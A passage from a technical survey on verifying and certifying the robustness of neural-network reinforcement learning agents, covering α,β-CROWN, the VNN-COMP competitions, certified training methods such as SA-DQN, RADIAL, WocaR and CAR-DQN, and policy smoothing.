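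Here too, extra work on each subproblem eventually takes more time than it saves. On another CIFAR-10 network, improving the limits of 20 chosen units per layer raised the number of proofs from 84 to 86 with almost no change in the average time. Improving the limits of all undecided units more than halved the number of subproblems again, but it doubled the average time and pushed one instance over the time limit.

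The hardest tests were to prove a stability condition, a kind of certificate for the whole control loop, for controllers of a cart with a pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor. The time limit was three days. For the cart, the input box extended 4.8, 3.6, 13.2 and 13.2 units on either side of zero in its four coordinates, whereas CARRL's cartpole agent lost reward steeply once its radius exceeded 0.1. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because the proof covers only a thin shell of states within the box and concerns a different network and a different question.

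Without clipping, the program finished none of these tasks in three days. With complete clipping, it verified the first quadrotor task in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems, and a version with a larger region in 29 hours. With relaxed clipping, it took 58 hours on the first quadrotor task and did not finish the larger-region version.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven programs on 16 main benchmarks. VNN-COMP runs all programs on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, an input set, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for proving the claim or finding a real counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts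 equally.

α,β-CROWN scored 1,567 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. It solved 2,575 instances and gave no wrong answers. It ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs have converged on the same recipe of linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors.

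α,β-CROWN came first again among 13 programs in July 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, came ninth. Its place suggests that tuned slopes alone leave many instances unsettled.

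Several benchmarks come from control and robotics. The table combines α,β-CROWN's results from 2025 with the average time limit per instance in 2026.

| Benchmark | Network's task | Inputs | Size of the input set | Average limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise an aircraft when to turn | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve | Certify the safety of a controller | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
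| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft by camera | 4 | Pieces of the state space | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| MetaRoom | Recognise objects from a robot's camera | 5,376 | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |

ACAS Xu is closest to CARRL's setting because its networks score five manoeuvres and the aircraft follows the best one. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days to solve and attempts at others never finished. In 2025, three programs solved every one within two minutes.

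The program can handle very large sets, up to the entire state space, when there are few inputs, but its successes with thousands of uncertain pixels involve tiny errors, such as a camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. LinearizeNN avoids this limit by joining the controller to a second network that generates the camera image. The verifier then works with four numbers instead of separate pixels. Two describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two describe variations in the scene. The guarantee covers only images that the second network can produce.

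A large input is also easier to verify if most of it is certain. In one benchmark, networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 sensor readings, and in some instances 2 to 16 of those readings vary by 5 to 40 percent. α,β-CROWN and five other programs solved all 62 instances.

The guarantees also depend on computer arithmetic. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which neither the verifier nor the network uses. For an agent, rounding matters only when two actions have almost equal bounds or a value is very close to a safety threshold.

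### Reinforcement learning policies

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares verification programs on policies for ACAS Xu and three other tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), and flying an aircraft back into formation with its leader (Dubins rejoin). All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed list of actions, and the programs check whether sensor noise can lead to an unsafe choice.

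On ACAS Xu, many of the programs take similar amounts of time. On the other three tasks their times differ more, and methods based on linear bounds pull ahead of exact solvers as the number of instances grows. Marzari and colleagues single out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl for how well they scale. They plot cumulative time over many instances, which helps in planning a check before release but does not give the time for one decision.

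The survey's exact timings are for the harder problem of mapping all the states where a policy acts unsafely. PREMAP, a program that also uses linear bounds, took 32 seconds to map about 75 percent of the unsafe region for CartPole. It took 85 seconds to map a similar share for LunarLander and 656 seconds to map 79 percent for Dubins rejoin. An agent doesn't need such a map to choose its next action, so we can infer little from these times about how fast it could decide.

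### Minutes per proof, milliseconds per decision

The time limit in the main benchmarks of 2026 averaged 141 seconds per instance, about 76,000 times as long as CARRL took to compute bounds for all 11 headings.

The competition reports, the survey, and Zhou and colleagues' paper all use α,β-CROWN to check a finished network. None of them describes an agent that runs it at every step to choose its action, at any ε.

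This may be more feasible than the time limits suggest. On one difficult ACAS Xu instance, the program processed 5.5 million subproblems in 19 seconds on a desktop graphics card, or about 285,000 per second. GSG-CROWN processed 280 cells in two seconds, though on different hardware and a different network. If the collision-avoidance agent had a tenth of a second per decision, the faster rate would allow 28,500 subproblems, or about 2,600 for each of its 11 headings. That is enough to divide each of two uncertain inputs into 50 slices, or each of four into seven.

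The estimate understates the fixed time needed for each instance. Easier ACAS Xu instances took about a second each, although they needed only about 12,600 subproblems on average, which would take 0.04 seconds at the faster rate. Most of that second was probably spent preparing the problem. An agent uses the same network at every step, so it could do some of this preparation in advance, but the rest would have to be much faster.

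### Stopping at a deadline

As with GSG-CROWN, the agent can stop the program at any time and use the lowest bound among the current subproblems. This bound remains sound when the program splits units, because every state makes each split unit either active or inactive and so belongs to one of the subproblems.

In the one-ReLU example with ε = 1, suppose the deadline arrives just after the split, when β has reached only 0.8. The two subproblems have lower bounds of −0.2 and 0, so A's value is at least −0.2. This is below the true worst case of 0 but still exceeds B's −0.3, so the agent correctly chooses A.

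With cuts or clipping, the valid lower bound on an action's value is the smaller of the threshold and the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems. For example, a program checking whether the value stays above 0.2 may discard states once it has shown that their values exceed 0.2. If the lowest remaining bound is then 0.5, the action is still only guaranteed to be worth at least 0.2.

An agent could use such thresholds to decide which actions to spend its time on. It would first compute quick lower bounds for all actions, as CARRL does, and use the highest as the threshold. It would then rule out any action whose value at a sampled state is below the threshold, and spend the remaining time on the others. Whenever it proved a higher bound for one of them, that bound would become the new threshold. The agent's guaranteed value would therefore never fall with more computation, although when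 time ran out, another action might still have a better true worst case.

The competition results do not show how well this would work. In the competition, a program that runs out of time scores nothing even if its bound was almost good enough, whereas an agent can often rank its actions correctly with a slightly loose bound. A simulator could be used to test this without faster hardware, because it can pause while the program computes. Running the collision-avoidance agent over many episodes with a radius of 0.5 metres and nearly exact bounds would show how much of its caution comes from the bound gap.

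## Training Q-networks that are easier to certify

α,β-CROWN spends more computation on the bounds of a finished network. The opposite approach changes the network during training until even cheap bounds are tight. On Atari games, it has produced agents whose preferred action provably cannot change on nearly all the frames they meet, often with little loss of reward. But these proofs are for a radius of 1/255, which is one grey level per pixel. The scores at larger radii come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

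### How training tightens a bound

Two networks can have identical outputs and very different bounds. Suppose an action is worth

Q = 0.5 + w·ReLU(s) − w·ReLU(s)

where two separate units compute the two ReLUs and s lies between −ε and ε. The action is worth 0.5 in every state, whatever the weight w. Intervals treat the two terms as independent and return 0.5 − wε. With w = 10 and ε = 0.1, the certified bound is −0.5. Ordinary training compares only the outputs with the rewards, so it has no reason to reduce w. If the training loss also includes the bound, gradient descent shrinks w, and the bound becomes exact at w = 0.

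Training can also push undecided ReLUs away from their kink. If a unit's input ranges from c − ρ to c + ρ and the unit is undecided, the vertical distance between Fast-Lin's two lines is

(ρ² − c²)/(2ρ)

This distance shrinks to zero as |c| approaches ρ, where the unit is no longer undecided. Changing the unit's offset changes c, and shrinking its weights reduces ρ. For a unit in the first layer and an ℓ∞ set, ρ is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. If ε doubles, the weights must therefore be halved to keep ρ constant, which makes the unit half as responsive to real changes in the input.

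### SA-DQN: penalising a possible change of action

Zhang and colleagues start from a model called the state-adversarial decision process, in which a policy's value is the reward it collects against the strongest permitted adversary. They prove that this model may have no optimal policy, at least among policies that use only the current observation. Their example has three states. In each state, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states.

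With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy is worth 100 from every state without an adversary and 0 with one. Choosing at random is worth 50 from every state. Always taking the action that suits states 2 and 3 is worth 100 from those states but 0 from state 1. No policy is best from all three starting states.

They also prove a limit on the damage an adversary can do:

loss of value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities)

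With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is 19,802, although no policy can have a discounted return above 100. The limit is therefore too loose to be a usable guarantee, but it does give a reason to keep the agent's actions stable. A Q-network picks a single action, so the change in its action probabilities is either 0 or 1, and the limit is informative only if the action cannot change in any state.

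SA-DQN adds a penalty for each training state s to the ordinary loss:

penalty = max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner maximum runs over all perturbed states ŝ in the set and all actions a other than a*, the action with the highest value at s. If this maximum is negative, a* has the highest value at every state in the set. The penalty stops falling once the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least c throughout the set. Both Q-values come from the same state, so SA-DQN avoids the weakness of CARRL's certificate, which compares bounds from different states.

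One version of SA-DQN searches for the inner maximum with a gradient attack, which may miss the worst state. The other uses a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on that maximum. The table compares the two versions, both trained and tested at ε = 1/255. Averages are over 50 episodes, and the attack used in testing takes ten gradient steps. "Certified" is the percentage of actions proven not to change under any perturbation within that radius.

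| Game | Attack version: clean | Attacked | Certified | Bound version: clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 0% | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

On Pong, both versions withstand the attack perfectly, but only the second has any certificate. The first agent may still be robust, since its 0 percent certification rate could be due to loose bounds, but withstanding this attack does not prove that it is safe.

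Training took about 50 hours with bounds and 40 hours with attacks, compared with 15 hours for an ordinary Q-network on the same kind of graphics card.

### RADIAL-RL: penalising overlapping bounds

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, replaced the relaxation with plain intervals and changed the penalty. Their method, RADIAL-RL, computes a separate lower and upper bound for each action. For a chosen action a and every other action y, it minimises

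(Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) × max{0, upper(y) − lower(a) + half of (Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))}

and leaves out every action y that is worth more than a. The second factor measures how far the two actions' bounds overlap, plus a margin. The first makes the overlap matter more when the wrong action would be costly.

For example, suppose action A has a Q-value of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.8. Actions B and C have Q-values of 0.8 and 0.1, and both have an upper bound of 0.9. Their bounds overlap A's by the same 0.1, but the penalty is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.015 for B and 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4 for C. Training therefore mainly separates C's bounds from A's, since choosing B instead of A would lose little reward.

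SA-DQN uses the same required margin between Q-values for every pair of actions. Oikarinen and colleagues give this margin as 1 and note that when two actions truly differ by less, a network can reach it only with inflated Q-values. In one episode of Freeway, SA-DQN's estimates were consistently too high. Such errors would matter for an agent like CARRL, which relies on the Q-values themselves.

RADIAL's weakness is that the bounds it compares can come from different states, so it may penalise an overlap even when one action is better in every state in the set. The results are still good. All agents in the next table were trained at a radius of 1/255 and tested against a ten-step gradient attack at the radius shown.

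| Game | RADIAL: clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 | SA-DQN at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.4% | −19.8 |
| Freeway | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% | 27.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.1% | 1,130 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% | 3,350 |

A high certification rate at one radius is a poor predictor of performance at a larger one. SA-DQN has certificates for every Pong action at 1/255 but loses almost every point at 5/255, while RADIAL has fewer certificates and wins every point. The Freeway score rises slightly under attack. The attack only tries to change the agent's action, and the new action can be better, so these scores may overstate robustness.

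Including ordinary training, RADIAL took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

### What a certified episode covers

If every action in an episode is certified, no attack within the radius can change any of those actions. Given the same random events, the game passes through the same frames and ends with the same score. Zhang and colleagues could therefore certify the total reward for their Pong test episodes.

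A game with a different random start passes through other frames, whose bounds nobody has computed, and there are too many starts to check them all. The certificates are therefore like a classifier's verified accuracy on a test set, which does not cover new images. Oikarinen and colleagues don't call this kind of training a "certified defence", the common name, because it may suggest a guarantee on unseen data. Still, if 50 randomly started episodes are all fully certified, one can be 95 percent confident that at least 94 percent of all starts would also lead to fully certified episodes.

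Finding the worst outcome is harder when some actions lack certificates. If n frames each allow m possible actions, it can take mⁿ games, or 59,049 for ten frames with three actions each. One early mistake can also lead to frames that the original episode never reached, so even certifying 99 percent of actions does not guarantee 99 percent of the reward.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses certified bounds to list the actions an attacker might be able to cause, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. On RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under the gradient attack but 0 on this test, while RADIAL scored 45,770. The greedy test is not a proof, because taking the lowest-valued action at each step may not produce the lowest total reward. In the first 80 frames of Freeway, it matched an exhaustive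 search in 37 of 40 episodes at two intermediate radii and overestimated the worst-case reward in the other three.

### WocaR-RL: learning a worst-case value

SA-DQN and RADIAL make individual decisions more stable, but the consequences of a wrong decision depend on where the agent is. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes so close to a bomb that a small error would be fatal, though it would be harmless on the other route.

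Their method, WocaR-RL, trains an additional network to estimate what each action is worth if the attacks continue at every later step. After the agent takes action a, earns r and reaches state s′, the training target for this network is

r + γ × min Q_worst(s′, a′)

where the minimum runs over the actions a′ that some perturbation of s′ could make the agent choose. WocaR finds them from certified bounds: an action is possible if its upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action.

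Suppose two headings give no immediate reward. The first takes the vehicle close to another agent, where an attacker could trick it into an action with a value of −0.2. The second keeps it at a distance, where every possible action has a value of at least 0.6. With γ = 0.99, their training targets are −0.198 and at least 0.594, so the agent learns to avoid the first heading before the danger arises. CARRL's Q-values cannot reflect this difference because they are calculated as if the agent will choose correctly from the next step on.

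If WocaR's set of possible actions were exact, repeating this update would converge to the true worst-case value of the agent's policy. Loose bounds add actions that no attack can cause, which makes the value too low. In practice, a neural network learns the value from a sample of experience, so the value is an estimate without a certificate.

The agent chooses its actions with another network, which learns from a weighted mixture of ordinary and worst-case values. Its training also uses SA-DQN's penalty, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in each state. In Pong, the penalty is therefore larger when the ball is near the paddle than when it is far away.

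Liang and colleagues tested BankHeist agents against three attacks with a perturbation size of 3/255. The gradient attack is designed to change the agent's action, MinBest minimizes the probability of the agent's preferred action, and PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to plan perturbations over time.

| Agent | Clean | Gradient attack | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
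| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

RADIAL's score barely drops under the gradient attack but falls by more than half under PA-AD at the same radius. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise argues that defences that only stabilise the policy are insufficient against stronger attacks. WocaR took 18 hours to train, about the same as RADIAL.

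### CAR-DQN: training on the largest errors

A more recent method starts from the error that Q-learning minimises, the difference between Q(s, a) and its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Ordinary training reduces the average error. If the error is 1 in one state out of a thousand and zero in the others, the average is only 0.001, but an attacker can choose an observation that exploits that one state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that robustness requires keeping the largest error, known as the Bellman infinity-error, small. The paper extends work they presented in 2024.

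For each training example, CAR-DQN uses either intervals or a gradient attack to compute the largest error that any perturbation of the observation could produce. It then gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors.

Their experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from including the perturbed observations. On RoadRunner, an agent that minimised the ordinary average error scored 0 under attack at 1/255. Averaging the worst perturbed errors equally over all examples raised this to 36,760, and emphasising the largest errors raised it to 48,230. An agent trained on just the single worst example in each batch scored only 25,160 even on accurate observations, and less than 1 percent of its actions had certificates.

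Li and colleagues also compared the four methods under the same conditions, training all of them at 1/255. The table shows the lower of the scores under the gradient attack and MinBest.

| Game and method | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 | 99.1% | 27 h |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,329 | 733 | 98.2% | 12 h |
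| BankHeist, WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,302 | 1,041 | 98.7% | 20 h |
| BankHeist, CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 1,332 | 1,191 | 97.4% | 14 h |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 81.9% | 27 h |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 | 99.4% | 12 h |
| RoadRunner, WocaR | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 95.6% | 20 h |
| RoadRunner, CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 47,526 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76.0% | 14 h |

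CAR-DQN scores highest on BankHeist, but RADIAL, the quickest to train, still scores clearly higher on RoadRunner at the larger radii. Liang and colleagues had reported a RoadRunner score for WocaR more than six times RADIAL's. The two comparisons used different attacks, and Li and colleagues retrained WocaR because its original code wraps the games differently, so neither comparison shows whether WocaR or RADIAL is better.

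The certification rates also vary from test to test. SA-DQN's rate on RoadRunner is 47.5 percent in its original paper, 60.2 percent in the RADIAL paper and 81.9 percent in this comparison. CAR-DQN's rate is 76.0 percent in this comparison and 94.7 percent in another experiment by the same team. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

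Tighter bounds help after training, but they do not necessarily help during it. Zhang and colleagues considered plain intervals too loose for stable training, so they combined them with CROWN's backward pass. Oikarinen and colleagues tried both kinds of bound with RADIAL. On RoadRunner, the network trained with intervals scored 44,495 on accurate observations and 23,820 under attack at 5/255, while the one trained with the tighter bounds scored 35,240 and 18,315. Pong showed no difference, and on Freeway the tighter bounds gave a slightly better score on accurate observations but a worse one at 5/255.

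The choice of penalty also matters, since SA-DQN scored 0 on BankHeist when trained with intervals alone. These experiments compare rewards rather than certification rates and cover only a few games.

The same puzzle arises for the certificates themselves in image classification, where networks trained with intervals often have more certified images than networks trained with tighter relaxations. Jovanović and colleagues, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), attribute this to two properties that make training by gradient descent harder. Tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, and they can depend on the weights in a more complicated way.

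CROWN's usual rule can produce such a jump. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the rule chooses a slope of 0 for the lower line, and the lower bound on the unit's output is 0. If the upper limit rises to 1.01, the rule chooses a slope of 1, and the bound drops to −1. The gradient computed before the jump does not reflect this drop. Interval limits hardly change between the two cases.

Later methods for image classifiers mostly keep the intervals but make them less restrictive. One approach computes the intervals for a small box around a successful attack instead of the whole perturbation set. The loss is then no longer an upper bound on the true worst case, so proving the finished network's robustness requires a separate, tighter verifier. Another approach smooths the loss to make training with tighter relaxations easier.

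### The price of a larger radius

An agent can be perfectly robust by ignoring its observations. Oikarinen and colleagues saw something close to this when they raised RADIAL's margin from half to three quarters of the difference between two Q-values. The RoadRunner agent then scored 4,870 both with accurate observations and under attack at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, compared with 44,495 on accurate observations with the usual margin. They suspect that the requirement was too strict and that the policy collapsed into a simple one. An alternative version of RADIAL had certificates for all its actions on Freeway but scored only 21.75, against 33.2 for the standard version.

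Requiring certificates always restricts the policy to some extent. If two states are certified for different actions within ℓ∞ balls of radius ε, the balls cannot overlap, because the network would have to prefer both actions in any shared state. The two states must therefore differ by more than 2ε in at least one input. For images with ε = 1/255, some pixel must differ by more than two grey levels. A bright ball moving across a dark screen easily causes such a difference, which may explain why requiring certificates lowers reward so little in Atari games.

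The requirement is much harder to meet when the position is uncertain. With ε = 0.5 metres, no amount of training could give the collision-avoidance agent certificates both for turning left when its neighbour is in one place and for turning right when the neighbour is 0.8 metres further along one axis.

Li and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. They prove that the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one if no permitted perturbation changes which action is truly optimal. They consider exceptions to this condition negligible in complex tasks, and their Atari scores are consistent with this. But the result does not cover the larger uncertainty for which CARRL was designed, because an error of half a metre in position, or of 7 pixels in the height of a Pong ball, can easily change the optimal action.

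A large radius makes learning harder even where the conflict does not arise. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training against attacks that are too strong may make the task unsolvable, so that the agent learns nothing, while attacks that are too weak add little robustness. SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN all raise ε gradually from zero, typically over 4 million steps.

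The penalty based on bounds can also improve performance when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with 376 inputs, using a version of their method for continuous actions. Its average reward without any attack rose from 5,271 to 6,401 when they added the penalty.

One can also build the restriction into the network instead of using a penalty. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses a network in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any input. A perturbation of size ε can then narrow the gap between two scores by at most 2ε, so the preferred action stays the same as long as ε is less than half its lead over the runner-up. Computing this certificate takes only an ordinary pass through the network. However, using these bounds in CARRL would not change its choices, because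 they lower every action's score by the same ε and so keep the actions in the same order.

### The largest radii with useful rewards

The largest radius in Li and colleagues' comparison was 5/255, about 2 percent of a pixel's range. At that radius, CAR-DQN kept 88 percent of its clean score on BankHeist, and RADIAL kept 50 percent on RoadRunner. RADIAL also did well at 5/255 in two games from ProcGen, a benchmark that tests agents on levels they have not seen. On new levels of Fruitbot, its average score was 25.8 under attack and 26.1 without. All of these scores were measured against particular attacks and are not certified, since the certification rates are for a radius of 1/255.

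Work on larger radii continues. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) adds staged training to RADIAL. The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) combines Zhang and colleagues' penalty with a learned attacker to train a car-racing agent on images with a radius of 8/255.

Policies for robots with a few numerical inputs can be certified at much larger radii. Zhang and colleagues scaled each input by its standard deviation, trained policies that output continuous actions, and certified how far each action, whose full range is 2, could move. In Reacher, a task in which a robot arm moves to a target, the radius was 1.5 standard deviations. The certified range of each action averaged 0.142 for their policy, compared with 1.054 for an ordinary policy. The strongest of five attacks lowered their policy's reward from −5.2 to −12.4 and the ordinary policy's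 from −4.4 to −27.9. The reward could therefore still fall considerably when the actions were certified to change little.

A network trained this way could also help CARRL. When the lower bound of an ordinary agent's preferred action exceeds every other action's upper bound, CARRL chooses the same action. The two can differ only where the bounds overlap, and there tighter bounds should bring CARRL's choice closer to the one it would make with exact worst-case values. Oikarinen and colleagues mention CARRL as a method for fixed networks but do not combine it with RADIAL. To test the combination, one could retrain the collision-avoidance network with a separate radius for each input, 0.5 metres for the neighbour's position and zero for the rest, and then run CARRL on it with the same fast bounds as before.

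## Policy smoothing: guarantees from random noise

The certificates described so far follow a set of states through the network layer by layer, and most of them concern one decision at a time. Policy smoothing treats the network as a black box. The agent adds random noise to each observation before acting, and its results over thousands of games give a bound on how much reward an attacker with a given budget could take away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) proved such a guarantee for the reward of a whole episode in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee works for networks of any size and bounds the reward itself, whereas CARRL bounds the network's estimate of the reward. However, the attacker's budget has to cover the whole episode, and the budgets certified for games played from images are very small.

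### Why noise limits an attacker

Suppose an agent observes a single number and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ before passing it to the network. Without an attack, the network's input follows a bell curve centred on the true value. An attacker who shifts the observation by τ shifts the whole curve by τ. If τ is small compared with σ, the two curves mostly overlap, so the probability that the input falls in any given range changes little. An outcome that was common before the attack must therefore still be fairly common.

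The theorem makes this precise. The return is the total reward of an episode. Suppose that the agent, with noise but no attack, achieves a return above C with probability p. Under any attack of total size τ or less,

probability of a return above C ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

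The formula describes the agent that the shift would hurt most. An upward shift in the observation makes low values rarer, so the most vulnerable agent with a success rate of p is one that succeeds only when the noisy value is low. For p = 0.9, it succeeds when the noise is below 1.28σ. After an upward shift of σ, it succeeds only when the noise is below 0.28σ, and its success rate falls to 0.61. A shift of 2σ reduces the rate to 0.24, and a shift of 3σ to 0.04. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem from 1933, proves that no other agent with the same p does worse. The formula therefore gives a lower bound for any agent with that success rate, without requiring knowledge of how the agent works.

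The same argument works with many inputs. If the noise has the same σ in every coordinate, it looks the same from every direction, and only the length of the attacker's shift matters. The budget is therefore an ℓ2 norm, taken over all the perturbations in the episode:

τ = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²)

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or save it for the moments that matter most, such as when the ball in Pong approaches the paddle.

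### An attacker who watches the agent

This argument is enough for an image classifier, because the attacker chooses the shift before the noise is drawn. In a game, the attacker can watch the agent and adapt. If the agent swerves left only when the first noise value is very low, an attacker who sees the swerve learns that the value was very low. The attacker can then save the budget for games in which the agent is still doing well. The second perturbation now depends on the first noise value, so the noisy observations together no longer follow the shifted Gaussian that the classifier's proof assumes.

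Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound still holds. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, then work backwards from the end of the episode. Given the history up to some step, the worst possible success rate depends on how much budget remains, not on how the attacker divides it between that step and the next. Moving the later perturbation into the earlier step therefore doesn't change the worst case. Repeating this shifts the whole budget to the first observation, before the attacker has learned anything, so the simple formula applies.

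The proof considers all possible games and agents with the same p, and in the worst of them an early error ruins everything that follows. In other games, a real attacker may not do best by putting the whole perturbation into the first frame. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attack achieves exactly the value in the formula, so a better guarantee would need information about the game or the agent beyond p.

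The lack of such information makes the guarantee weak in long games. In a version of Pong that ends after the first goal, usually after about 100 steps, the certified result was better than an undefended agent's result under an actual attack. In the full game, which ends when one side scores 21 goals, it was not. Each round of Pong has little effect on the next, so one false frame can affect only a goal or so, but the formula allows for a game in which it affects all of them.

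### From noisy games to a certified return

Computing the certificate mainly requires playing many games. Kumar and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes with noise and no attacker, and counted how often the return exceeded each threshold. They lowered these frequencies slightly to allow for sampling error, applied the formula to each, and added up the results to get a lower bound on the expected return.

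For example, suppose a game is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the agent scores at least 1 point in 90 percent of games and 2 points in 50 percent. Its expected return is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. If τ equals σ, the two probabilities under attack are at least 0.61 and 0.16, so the expected return is at least 0.77.

The certificates have a confidence level of 95 percent, so the sampling procedure produces a bound that is too high at most one time in twenty. The standard correction for sampling error lowers each frequency by 0.014 with 10,000 episodes and by 0.14 with 100. One episode took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for single-goal Pong and about 1.4 seconds for Freeway, so a certificate based on 10,000 episodes takes roughly one hour for Pong and four for Freeway. The sampling happens before release. During play, the agent draws one noise vector and runs its network once per step.

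More games make the certificate only slightly stronger. If an agent wins all 10,000 of its noisy games, one can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is at least 99.97 percent. The formula then guarantees that it wins at least half its games for budgets up to 3.4σ. The limit would be 1.9σ after 100 straight wins and 4.5σ after a million. Certifying a much larger budget therefore requires a larger σ.

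### Why more noise costs reward

A larger σ strengthens the guarantee by reducing τ/σ, but it also lowers p by hiding more of the observation. The invented numbers below show this trade-off for an agent that either wins or loses.

| σ | Wins without an attack | Guaranteed at τ = 0.2 | At τ = 0.4 | At τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 63% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 51% | 32% | 7% |

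The best σ depends on the budget. At τ = 0.8, the noisiest agent has the best guarantee, but that guarantee is only 7 percent, and the agent loses 30 percent of its games even without an attack.

Real agents can lose far more than this. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) added noise with σ = 0.1 to the observations of an already trained Pong agent (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and its score dropped from 21 to −20.8. In Freeway, the same noise reduced an ordinary agent's score from 34 to 22.2. Agents from SA-DQN and RADIAL, which are trained to keep their action stable under small perturbations, did no better in either game. Training with noise helps, and Kumar and colleagues trained all their smoothed agents that way.

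### CROP: certificates for actions and for returns

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use noise to certify single actions as well as returns. For a single action, the agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the Q-values change smoothly with the observation, so a small perturbation cannot reverse a clear lead. The preferred action stays the same for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most

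r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where q₁ and q₂ are the average Q-values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible output is 0 and its highest is 1.

The range used for rescaling can greatly affect the certified radius. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the two averages are 3 and −3, σ is 0.1 and the agent uses 100 noisy copies. If the network's outputs can range from −10 to 10, the certified radius is 0.007. If they range from −3.5 to 3.5, it is 0.086. Nobody knows the true range of a trained Q-network, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a sample of states. Sun and colleagues object that too narrow an estimate would make the radius too large. However, Wu and colleagues also clip the network's outputs to the estimated range, so the certificate should still hold for the clipped agent, although clipping may make the agent play worse.

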